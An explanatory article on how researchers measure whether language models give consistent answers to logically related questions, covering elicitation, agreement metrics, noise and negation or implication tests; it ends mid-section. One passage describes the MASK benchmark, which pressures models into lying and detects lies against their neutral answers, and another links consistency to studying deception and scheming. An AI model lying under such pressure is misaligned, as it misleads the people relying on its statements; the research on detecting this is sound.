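# Consistency and coherence of the beliefs language models express

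## What it means for a language model to express a belief

A language model is a computer program that continues text. When it is given a factual question, the continuation usually reads like a belief, such as a yes, a no or a probability. Researchers have found that these answers sometimes contradict one another. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in separate conversations, whether the Ajay River lies south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, so the right answers are no and yes. The model answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and no to the second in 126 of 200.

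The model wrote out some reasoning before each answer. In one response about the river, it placed India in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. In a response to the reversed question, it identified the same two countries but left out the hemispheres, and concluded that places on different continents are not south of one another "in a meaningful geographic sense". Across 4,834 such pairs of questions and 15 models, the share of pairs with a systematic contradiction of this kind ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Newer models have a similar problem. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a "not", as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52%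 of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%.

An *expressed belief* is whatever a model affirms, denies or assigns a probability to when someone asks. The term deliberately takes no position on what, if anything, lies behind the words. A person who asserts something represents herself as believing it, but philosophers dispute whether a language model can assert anything, as Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Assertion and Belief*. *Consistency* is agreement among a model's answers to questions whose answers are linked by logic or meaning. *Coherence* is the corresponding property of stated probabilities, which are coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced them all.

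### From a prompt to an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a prompt, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, feeds the longer text back in and repeats. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product with one factor per token:

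$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay put afterwards.

Suppose a model is asked a yes-or-no question and gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40%. The software then picks the answer the user sees. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely token, so the answer is always yes. *Sampling* draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so 40% of answers are no. Lowering a setting called the *temperature* (T) makes sampling more like greedy decoding. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The share of no answers falls from 40% at T = 1 to about 31% at T = 0.5, and approaches zero as T does. The network's computation is the same whether the user gets yes or no.

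Random sampling is only one reason why the same model gives different answers to one question. The probabilities depend on the whole prompt, so a change of wording produces a new distribution, and no step in the computation compares it with the old one. The probabilities also depend on the text the model has just written. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about cases such as how likely a player in the party game Werewolf is to be the werewolf. They sampled five pieces of reasoning per case and asked for a probability several times after each one. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. Some variation can remain even at temperature zero. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that token probabilities from OpenAI's interface varied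 between runs on an identical prompt.

Researchers need to distinguish contradictions from noise. Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question at temperature 0.7 and flagged a pair of question versions only if their shares of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points. They also required the errors to match the model's general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. When they drew 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates of flagged pairs, on average only 76% of those pairs held up, even though the criteria were fairly strict.

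### Base models, instruction tuning and reasoning models

Developers build these systems in stages, and the stage matters for what counts as asking. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. Give it a bare question and it may carry on with more questions, as an exam paper would, so testers write prompts whose natural continuation is an answer. *Instruction tuning* is further training that makes a base model answer requests, first on examples of good replies and usually then on human judgements of which replies are better. A *reasoning model* has gone through reinforcement learning that teaches it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Its probability of giving answer *a* is a sum over all the reasoning *r* it might write:

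$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

No one can compute that sum, because the possible pieces of reasoning are far too many. Testers can only sample from it.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that the usual training objectives score each answer separately. Supervised training adjusts θ to raise the sum of log *p*(*y* | *x*) over a collection of prompts and target replies. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward for the model's outputs. Neither objective contains a term that compares the answer about the Ajay River with the answer to the reversed question. Pres and colleagues grant that such training may still produce consistent answers if the model is expressive enough and the data are broad enough.

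### Three ways of asking

*Elicitation* is the procedure for getting a model to express a belief. It consists of the prompt, the answer format and the sampling settings. Three forms are common.

The way to measure a model's belief that takes the least compute is to record a single answer. Under greedy decoding, however, the answer is "yes" whether the model gives "yes" a probability of 51% or 99%. A single answer can also make a model appear to have an opinion when it hardly has one, because the settings affect whether it commits to an answer. When allowed 1,024 tokens for reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "unknown" at least once in ten responses on 27.1% of the questions that Arcuschin and colleagues asked. With 64,000 tokens, it did so on only 6.5%. About 80% of the contradictory pairs under the larger allowance involved questions that the model had answered "unknown" at least once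 under the smaller one.

*Repeated sampling* means asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers. The count is imprecise when samples are few. For example, seven yeses out of ten have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The frequency of an answer also need not be a degree of belief. A sensible respondent asked whether a fair die will land below six answers "probably yes" every time, although the probability is five in six. Where developers expose the token probabilities, testers can read the shares of "Yes" and "No" instead of counting. That works poorly when a model reasons first, because the reasoning has often determined the answer before the model reaches the answer token. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore reads token probabilities for models that do not reason and asks reasoning models to write a number.

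That written number is a *stated probability*, and whether to trust it is unsettled. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites Hu and Levy's argument that token probabilities are the more faithful measure, but uses stated probabilities because reading token probabilities and sampling repeatedly were both infeasible at its scale. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters for the claim that the confidence models put into words is less reliable than the confidence in their token probabilities, and more likely to be too high. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, the probabilities a model stated for its own choices differed from those its actual choices implied.

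*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) proposes a test of whether the probability a model states for a fact reflects all the information the model acts on. The test records the stated probability, the action the model then takes, and the truth. If the action helps predict the truth even for someone who already knows the stated probability, the model acted on information that the probability did not reflect.

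Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 prompts about every case in kidney-disease screening, Werewolf and the forecasting of survey experiments (one request for a numerical probability, two for ratings on a scale and thirteen for decisions). They then inferred one hidden number per case that best accounted for all the responses. The stated probability alone recovered over 90% of that number's predictive power for the best models, but much less for weak ones. This conflicts less with the sceptical findings than it seems to, because the measure reflects how well the cases are ordered. A model can rank patients well by risk and still state probabilities that are all too high, or act on a different threshold from the one in its instructions.

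### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

"Self-consistency" usually refers to a decoding method that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) named in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method samples many pieces of reasoning for one question and keeps only the most frequent final answer. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method relies on wrong answers differing from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a right answer reached in only 30% of samples can still be the most frequent if the errors are spread over many different answers. Pres and colleagues instead use the word for agreement across related questions, which the answers in the Ajay River example lack.

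Majority voting removes random variation from a model's answers, but it does not make them consistent with each other. If we draw one response to each of the two river questions, the chance that both are "no", which is a contradiction, is about 62%. If we instead take a majority vote over 200 responses to each question, both answers are "no" practically every time.

### Consistency is not accuracy, calibration or honesty

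An example from Gu and Chen (2026), *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, shows how consistency differs from accuracy. It pairs the question "Is it true that cats are mammals?" with a double negation, which asks whether it is false that cats are not mammals. The right answer to both is yes.

| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on the plain question** | Yes to both | Yes, then no to the double negation |
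| **Wrong on the plain question** | No to both | No, then yes to the double negation |

A model in the bottom left cell is consistent but believes, so to speak, that cats are not mammals. Each row of the right-hand column contains exactly one error, because two answers that contradict each other cannot both be true.

Gu and Chen tested 350 plain questions with four reformulations each. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the plain questions correctly, but it answered all five versions correctly for only 60.3% of the 350. Gu and Chen call the second figure "family consistency", but it also measures accuracy, since a model that gave five consistent wrong answers would fail too. Subtracting it from the first figure still isolates the contradictions, because the remaining 38.6% are cases where the model got the plain question right and at least one reformulation wrong.

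A forecaster is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, so that about 70% of the claims it calls 70% likely are true. If it rains every other day in a town, a model that gives rain a 99% chance and no rain a 1% chance every day is coherent but badly calibrated. A model that gives both rain and no rain a 70% chance is incoherent, and we can tell this without checking the weather. Pres and colleagues treat calibration as agreement between a model's description of itself and its behaviour, but they note that checking it requires an outside record of which answers were correct.

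A model is *honest* when what it states matches what it believes, even if the belief is false. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is made so that the listener will accept it. They first put the model under pressure to say something false, for instance by giving it the role of someone with a reason to deceive. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms to find the model's belief, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. If the neutral answers disagree, they record "no belief" and cannot count a lie against the model on that item. This rule is reasonable, but a model whose neutral answers disagreed on every item would get a perfect honesty score.

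Consistency matters chiefly because people can check it even when they cannot check the truth. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the example of a forecaster who puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. The forecaster must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second number is lower, at least one of the two is wrong, and people can tell this before the tournament starts. The check does not show which number is wrong, and a model can pass it while being wrong about both. Fluri and colleagues have in mind systems whose individual judgements no human is good enough to grade, where a contradiction may be the only error anyone can see. Tests for lying need consistency for a different reason, which is that they identify a lie by comparing it with the stable answer a model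 gives under neutral questioning. Smolin and Wilder extend the point to deception and scheming, which are useful descriptions of a model only if an observer can elicit its beliefs and predict its actions from them.

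## How consistency is measured

The check on Argentina's World Cup chances has the same form as other tests of consistency. A relation R holds among some questions and implies a relation S among their true answers, so the model's answers should satisfy S as well:

$$R(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies S(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to question *x*. A violation occurs when the relation R holds between questions but the model's answers do not satisfy S. For example, S requires the same answer to two questions that mean the same thing, and if one question negates the other, it requires one yes and one no. If the questions ask what the men's 100-metre record will be in 2028 and in 2032, the time given for 2032 must not be slower than the time given for 2028.

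Fluri and colleagues state the form in these terms and treat it as a case of metamorphic testing, a software engineering method in which testers run a program several times and check that a logical relation holds among the outputs. One violation shows that a model is inconsistent, but passing any number of checks doesn't show that it is consistent. For probabilities, S also needs some tolerance. Fluri and colleagues call a violation strong if it exceeds 0.2. The violation score in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) gives a gap more weight when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

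### Building a test

Testers usually take their base questions from an existing benchmark. For most purposes, each question should have only one right answer. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), for example, leaves out questions about which countries share a border. Albania and Bulgaria both border Greece, so a model that names one and then the other has not contradicted itself.

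The next steps are to generate related questions and to verify that R holds. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question, with hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "sound casual". They discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two versions asked for the same thing. They also required a second model, trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another, to confirm that each version followed from the other.

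Testers then give the model each version in a fresh session, because it may repeat an earlier answer if that answer is still in the context. Finally, they reduce the replies to comparable labels. Faghih and colleagues used "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted" for factual questions, and treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer in mathematics.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) studied 25 models as judges, which grade the output of other models. They reworded only the instruction ("Is this statement factually correct?" became "Is the following statement accurate?") and left the material being judged unchanged. Their 880 items therefore use only 40 pairs of instructions, few enough to check by hand.

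### What the scores count and what they hide

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs of related questions that get matching answers. When each question has many wordings, a stricter measure counts a question as unstable if any wording gets a different label. If nine wordings of a question get one label and a tenth gets another, 36 of the 45 possible pairs agree, so pairwise agreement is 80%, but the stricter measure counts the question as unstable. The share of unstable questions also tends to rise with the number of wordings, so it can't be compared between tests that use different numbers of wordings.

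Either score detects instability that a change in accuracy would miss. Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen-3 1.7B on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions. The model's accuracy was the same on the original wording as in a majority vote over all wordings, but the label differed for 23% of the questions. Correct answers gained in the majority vote offset those lost, and some labels only moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect accuracy.

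Some researchers measure agreement only among correct answers. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) scores right and wrong answers separately, on the view that a model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. This view has some merit, since a consistent wrong answer is more likely to mislead a user who takes consistency as a sign of knowledge. But measuring agreement only among correct answers requires an answer key, misses wrong answers that the model gives consistently, and includes lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and it repeats a right answer on a reworded question only a quarter of the time. That low agreement reflects guessing rather than an inconsistent belief.

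*Chance-corrected agreement* deals with the fact that accurate models agree with themselves more often whether or not their errors are stable. Suppose a model answers four-option questions in two wordings, gets 70% right in each, and picks the same option both times on 80% of the questions. If its errors were independent and fell evenly on the three wrong options, the expected agreement would be

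$$0.7 \times 0.7 + \frac{0.3 \times 0.3}{3} = 0.52$$

The first term is the chance that both answers are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong in the same way. The score is the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced the formula to compare two different models, but it can be adapted to compare one model's answers to two wordings of the same questions. If the model is 90% accurate on each wording, chance agreement is 0.81, and an observed agreement of 0.80 scores −0.07. Agreement can't fall below 0.80 at this accuracy, because the model must get both wordings right on at least 80% of the questions.

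The score still doesn't show where the disagreements lie. Here are two models that both get 70% right in each wording:

| Share of questions | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both wordings | 60% | 70% |
| Right in only one wording | 20% | 0% |
| Same wrong answer twice | 20% | 10% |
| Two different wrong answers | 0% | 20% |
| **Pairwise agreement** | 80% | 80% |
| **Chance-corrected agreement** | 0.58 | 0.58 |
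| **Right answers to the first wording that survive the second** | 86% | 100% |

Model X repeats its wrong answers but sometimes loses right ones, while Model Y always repeats its right answers and guesses when it doesn't know. An older measure, error consistency, checks only whether two answers are both right or both wrong, so it would give Model Y a perfect score even when its wrong answers differ. Goel and colleagues object to the measure for this reason.

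The correction also assumes that all questions are equally hard. Suppose a model knows half of the answers for certain and makes a new random guess on each of the rest every time, with a 40% chance of being right. Its accuracy is again 70%, its agreement is 64% and its score is 0.25. A positive score therefore doesn't show that the model has settled answers to the questions it finds hard.

For rules of the form "if the first is yes, the second must be yes", researchers measure *violations per applicable constraint*. *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?* (2022) divides the number of violations by the number of cases in which the model answers "yes" to the "if" part. Suppose a test contains 1,000 rules such as "if it is a dog, it is a mammal", and the model answers "no" to the first part of 900 of them. If it breaks 30 of the remaining 100, the violation rate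 is 30%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 3%. If a model answers "no" to nearly everything, very few rules apply, so its rate is based on only a few cases.

Some rules are also easier to satisfy by chance than others. Three of the four combinations of true and false satisfy "if A then B", but only two satisfy "exactly one of A and B". *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with the same kind of formula, (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). A model that satisfies a rule with probability 0.8 scores 0.2 if the rule is "if A then B" and 0.6 if it is "exactly one of A and B".

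### Separating noise from inconsistency

Testers repeat an identical prompt to find out how many contradictions come from random variation. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo each forecasting question in four different wordings, about 30% of the sets of answers contained a strong violation. When they used the same wording four times, 6% did, so random variation could explain about a fifth of the violations.

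Bellibatlu and colleagues build this comparison into their score. They give the judge wording A twice, then wording B twice. To measure the effect of rewording, they subtract the average agreement between repeats from the agreement between A and B. For example, when Llama-3 8B rated the coherence of summaries from one to five, its ratings matched on every repeat but on only 67% of reworded requests, a drop of 33 percentage points.

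This subtraction works badly for noisy models. Let *p*ₖ be the probability of answer *k* under wording A and *q*ₖ its probability under wording B. The expected difference is then

$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Big) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

A model that always answers yes to A and no to B scores −1, but one that answers yes to A 60% of the time and to B 40% of the time scores only −0.04, even though its usual answer also changes from yes to no. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret a result if repeats agree less than 90% of the time, which rules out 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. They adopted this threshold after a pilot in which a faulty decoding setting lowered agreement between repeats to 86% and the effect of wording disappeared entirely.

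Switching sampling off, as Faghih and colleagues did, can distort the result in the opposite direction. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under the other, greedy decoding turns a trivial difference into a contradiction. Comparing whole distributions of answers avoids this but takes more computation. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, drew 30 answers to each original question and 30 to the same question with an irrelevant sentence in front of it, then measured the distance between the two sets. Repeated runs also help researchers estimate how much of the variation in a model's scores is due to the prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation among question difficulty, prompt and run-to-run noise, and treats the prompt's share as only an upper bound when there are no repeated runs.

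### Faulty pairs and faulty grading

If two questions differ in meaning, a model can answer them differently and be right both times. Faghih and colleagues asked five people to check about 1,250 pairs of questions. These people agreed with the automatic filter on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports broad agreement between people and model judges on 500 reworded TruthfulQA questions. In samples from their five datasets, Richardson and colleagues' filter kept between 44% and 76% of the generated items, and each of two annotators accepted at least 88% of the items it kept.

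Error rates of a few percent in the rewordings matter little when measuring weak models but a lot when measuring strong ones. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini's answer to the original wording differed from its majority answer on 2.66% of questions. When Faghih and colleagues kept only rewordings that GPT-5 also approved, the figure fell to 1.35%. Llama-3 8B's figure fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. So perhaps half of the stronger model's apparent inconsistency came from bad rewordings, though the stricter filter also left fewer wordings per question.

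Bad rewordings have a larger effect on scores that fail a question over a single odd answer. If the 7.6% of GSM8K pairs on which people and the filter disagreed were all bad rewordings, spread evenly, about half of the questions would have at least one, since each question has 8.4 rewordings on average. Many of these would not change the answer, but it is hard to say how much of the 16% instability this score gives for GPT-4.1-mini comes from the model rather than from bad rewordings.

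Grading adds errors of its own. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity to the prompt came from rigid answer matching, which marks a correct answer as wrong if it uses a synonym. The variation shrank substantially when a model judged the answers instead. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), about 30% of one group of supposed errors were correct answers in a different form.

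A model judge can also affect the measurement, as Bellibatlu and colleagues' results show. Even a judge that mislabels only 2% of answers at random will make a perfectly consistent model appear inconsistent on about 4% of pairs. Faghih and colleagues reduce this error by accepting a label only when at least three of four judges agree.

### Refusals and constant answers

A model can score as consistent by declining to answer, because declining twice counts as agreement. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, Qwen-2.5 7B's label changed between wordings on only 1.8% of questions, against 13.9% for GPT-4.1. But Qwen-2.5 7B declined to answer about 97% of the questions and got only 0.4% right, while GPT-4.1 got 38% right. Testers can restrict the score to questions that a model attempts in both wordings, but for Qwen-2.5 7B that would leave only about 30 of the 1,129 questions.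 Bellibatlu and colleagues also record refusals separately from replies that their software can't read, because unreadable replies are formatting failures rather than decisions by the model.

A model can also score well by always giving the same answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark partly because it always listed the better of two candidates first, so a judge that always answered "A" was indistinguishable from a perfect one. One template had also reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made every judge look inconsistent. The new version shows each pair in both orders. A judge that always answers "A" is now 50% accurate, but its answers still agree perfectly across wordings.

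Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, given how often a model gives each answer. A model that answers yes to 95% of yes-or-no questions would give matching answers 90.5% of the time by chance. Another safeguard is to include pairs of questions that a consistent model must answer differently, like the two about the Ajay River.

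### Untangling consistency from accuracy

A model that always gives the same answer can be consistent without being accurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found several models that were highly consistent but often had low accuracy. More commonly, consistency and accuracy go together. Wu and colleagues found that answers that stayed stable when irrelevant context was added were more likely to be right. When they compared one right and one wrong answer to arithmetic word problems, the right answer was more stable about 92% of the time. For high-school statistics questions, the figure was 60%, not much above the 50% expected by chance.

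Part of the link between consistency and accuracy comes from the difficulty of the questions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* ran four models repeatedly on the same tasks. The models were right 82–87% of the time on tasks where they took at most two different courses of action, and 41–65% of the time on tasks where they took four or more. But easy tasks produce both stable behaviour and right answers. Among easy tasks alone, the gap disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and among hard tasks it reversed for three of the four models.

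One way to keep a model's skill at a task from raising its consistency score is to ask questions it can't get wrong. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, used questions with two or more correct answers. Models stuck to one answer 67–82% of the time on average, far more often than random choice would predict. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, wrote multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, and tested whether a model's belief stays the same as its input gets longer. But tests of factual consistency leave out such questions, because two different answers can both be true. Questions like these measure whether a model sticks to a choice, which may not predict whether it will contradict itself about a fact.

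## Negation, conjunction and implication

Many consistency tests use basic logical relations, each of which limits the combinations of yes and no answers a model can give without contradicting itself.

| Relation | Constraint | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Yes to exactly one of A and "not A" | An albatross is an organism: yes. An albatross is not an organism: yes. |
| Conjunction | Yes to "A and B" only if yes to both, and the reverse | Paris is in France: no. Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy: yes. |
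| Disjunction | Yes to "A or B" only if yes to at least one, and the reverse | Paris is in France: yes. Paris is in France or in Spain: no. |
| Implication | If yes to A, then yes to B | A golden retriever is a dog: yes. It is a mammal: no. |
| Transitivity | If yes to "A is a B" and "every B is a C", then yes to "A is a C" | A golden retriever is a dog: yes. Every dog is a mammal: yes. A golden retriever is a mammal: no. |
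| Mutual exclusion | Yes to at most one of A and B | A golden retriever is a mammal: yes. It is a reptile: yes. |

### Negation

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested models such as Google's BERT, which fill in a blank in a sentence. They inserted "not" or a similar word into tens of thousands of statements. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". On the largest group of facts, its top completion was the same with and without the negation 45% of the time, compared with 89% for a version of ELMo, an older model. The format forces a model to fill the blank even when it has no good answer, so these completions are weaker evidence of belief than a yes-or-no answer.

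Richardson and colleagues ran a similar test on 12 recent base models with up to 14 billion parameters, as part of a benchmark called ProbCT. They took pairs such as "A golden retriever is a ___" and "A golden retriever is not a ___" and estimated how likely a given word was to be a plausible continuation of each. Call these probabilities *p* and *q*. The word should fit exactly one of the two sentences, and the probability that it does is

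$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

A model passes an item if this exceeds 0.5, the value expected by chance. That happens only when one of *p* and *q* is above 0.5 and the other is below it. The models passed between 16% and 23% of items, so in about four out of five cases they treated the word much the same with or without "not". Some of these words were presumably implausible in both sentences, and treating those the same way would not be a contradiction.

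Models can contradict themselves when they answer questions. The albatross answers in the table came from Meta's Llama 2 70B. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites them from *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, by Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024). In their main tests, however, Ghosh and colleagues negated a fact by swapping its object instead of adding "not". This tests something different, because a model can deny both "She was born in Paris" and "She was born in Rome" without contradicting itself.

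Newer models handle a single "not" in a yes-or-no question fairly well. When Gu and Chen changed questions like "Is the ground wet?" to "Is the ground not wet?", the models got both versions right 92–99% of the time. Stacked negations were harder. Each question in one group of 50 had variants with up to three negations in front of a plain claim such as "cats are mammals". With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 answered every version correctly for only half of these questions.

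These error rates are far below the 52% of cases in which GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer to questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" in the tests by Yoon and colleagues. The question format may explain the gap, because an open question about Spain's capital has a very familiar answer, "Madrid", that competes with the right ones, and a yes-or-no question has no such answer.

A model that handles the word "not" correctly can also fail these tests. If it answers yes to everything, it contradicts itself on every pair of a claim and its negation. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, checked for this with 14,320 prompts. One prompt states that Savir will probably be at a party and asks whether it is true that Savir might be there. The right answer was yes for some prompts and no for others, both among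 prompts with negation and among those without. They scored each model by its accuracy on the yes items or the no items, whichever was lower, so a model that always gave the same answer would score zero. Only 9 of 29 models beat chance. Most of the 29 consistently favoured one answer, some yes and others no.

Hasan and colleagues also found that accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between two ways of writing the same negation, such as "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?" English usage may partly explain this because, as they point out, a question that begins "Is it not..." can sound like an invitation to say yes.

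### Conjunction and disjunction

De Morgan's laws connect "and" with "or". For example, "not both A and B" means the same as "not A, or not B". In Gu and Chen's tests, four of the five models answered correctly before and after every rewrite of this kind, and the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, did so for 96%. Ghosh and colleagues found one model that was consistent on De Morgan's laws only because it called every statement true.

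Models do worse when a question combines several conditions. *On the logical skills of large language models* (2025) tested models on yes-or-no questions about set membership. Each question joined several conditions with "and" and negated one of them. Two versions of Mistral Large from 2024 scored between 49% and 53%, close to chance, whatever the number of conditions.

Some violations of the conjunction rule are not mistakes. Suppose a model says yes to any claim it considers more than 50% likely. If A and B are independent and each is 70% likely, then "A and B" is only 49% likely. The model should say yes to A, yes to B and no to "A and B", which breaks the rule in the table. Hasan and colleagues include the opposite error, which philosophers call *conjunctivitis*, in their benchmark. A model makes this error when it infers "probably A and B" from "probably A" and "probably B".

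Transitivity has the same problem, because it combines two premises that may both be uncertain. Negation and implication from a single premise don't, because a claim and its negation can't both be more than 50% likely, and a golden retriever can't be more likely to be a dog than to be a mammal. Violating either rule is therefore better evidence of incoherence than violating the conjunction rule, unless the conjunction test uses facts to which the model assigns a probability close to 100%.

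### Implication and transitivity

*Are Red Roses Red?* (Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, 2019) tested whether models give the answers that their earlier answers imply. It tested three models that answer questions about pictures and four that answer questions about a passage of text. One of the picture models answered that there was one bird in a photograph, then answered "no" when asked if there was one bird, "yes" when asked if there were two and "no" when asked if there were any. The three picture models gave the implied answer 87–92% of the time when the second question asked about a necessary condition of the first answer ("How many zebras are there?" "4." "Are there any zebras?"), but only 73–81% of the time when it restated the first answer.

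The rate of such violations depends on the denominator. If a model affirms the premises of 200 out of 1,000 rules and denies the conclusions of 30 of those 200, it breaks 3% of all the rules but 15% of those that apply. The 15% figure also depends on how the rules are written. "If A, then B" is logically equivalent to its *contrapositive*, "if not B, then not A", which applies whenever the model denies B. If the model denies B for 600 of the 1,000 rules, the same 30 violations give a rate of 5%.

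ProbCT avoids this choice by comparing a model with chance, but chance is a high threshold. Random answers satisfy "if A, then B" 75% of the time and a transitivity rule 87.5% of the time. The 12 base models beat chance on 45–83% of implications and 35–81% of transitivity items. These figures are not rates of consistency, because a model can satisfy a rule more often than not and still fall below chance. Gemma 3 12B, for example, gave the premise an average probability of 0.70 and the conclusion 0.45. A pair with exactly those values breaks the rule with probability 0.70 × 0.55 ≈ 0.39, so it satisfies the rule about 61% of the time and counts as a failure because that is below 75%.

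Larger models did worse here, because they put more of their probability on the narrower claim. This probably reflects how people write. Someone who knows that golden retrievers are mammals will still usually describe one as a dog. The result is weak evidence that these models would deny that a golden retriever is a mammal if asked.

Gu and Chen include the rule in the prompt. The plain version of one question says that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version replaces the rule with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning got both versions right for only 72% of questions, while the other four models did so for 93–99%. Putting a question in the passive voice barely affected GPT-5.4-mini, which suggests that rewording alone was not the problem. The contrapositive version also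 requires a different inference, since the model has to rule out dry ground instead of applying the rule directly. According to Hasan and colleagues, an earlier study found that GPT-4 accepted a backward inference of this kind with "must" but rejected it with "might".

### Mutual exclusion

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three models that answer questions about pictures. The models were least consistent on mutually exclusive answers, at 42–50%, when guessing would give 50%. When a model had counted *n* objects and was then asked whether there were *n* + 1, consistency fell to 22–35%. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the models learned to produce numbers without learning to reason about a number in a question, because numbers appeared in 12.3% of the answers in the training data but only 0.3% of the questions.

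In ProbCT, the base models beat chance on 49–68% of pairs such as "mammal" and "reptile", but on only 9–32% of pairs of places, such as "Paris is in Germany" and "Paris is in France". The scores on places depend on how token probabilities are converted into plausibility. Other methods raised Gemma 3 12B's score from roughly 20% to 44% or 59%, whereas scores on negation stayed low under every method. ProbCT also requires exactly one of the two claims to hold, so a model that assigns low plausibility to both fails without contradicting itself.

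### Why negation goes wrong

Kassner and Schütze suspected that models handle negation badly because negated sentences are rare in training text. To test this, they trained BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The sentences described 200 subjects with ten pairs of opposite adjectives, so a sentence saying that something was good implied that it was not bad. BERT correctly completed about 90% of the training sentences but only 20% of new ones.

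Rarity therefore can't be the whole explanation. But BERT did just as badly on new positive sentences, so the experiment shows a broader failure to generalise rather than a special difficulty with "not". After further training on sentences labelled true or false, BERT classified every new sentence correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues' results also suggest that the right examples help. When they added implied questions to the training data, one model's consistency rose from 73% to 94% on new questions from the same generator, but only from 73% to 76% on questions written by people.

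Another explanation is that "not" changes the model's input too little. Inside the network, a layer updates the representation of each token by taking a weighted sum over the tokens in the context:

$$z_j = \sum_k \alpha_{j,k}\, W x_k$$

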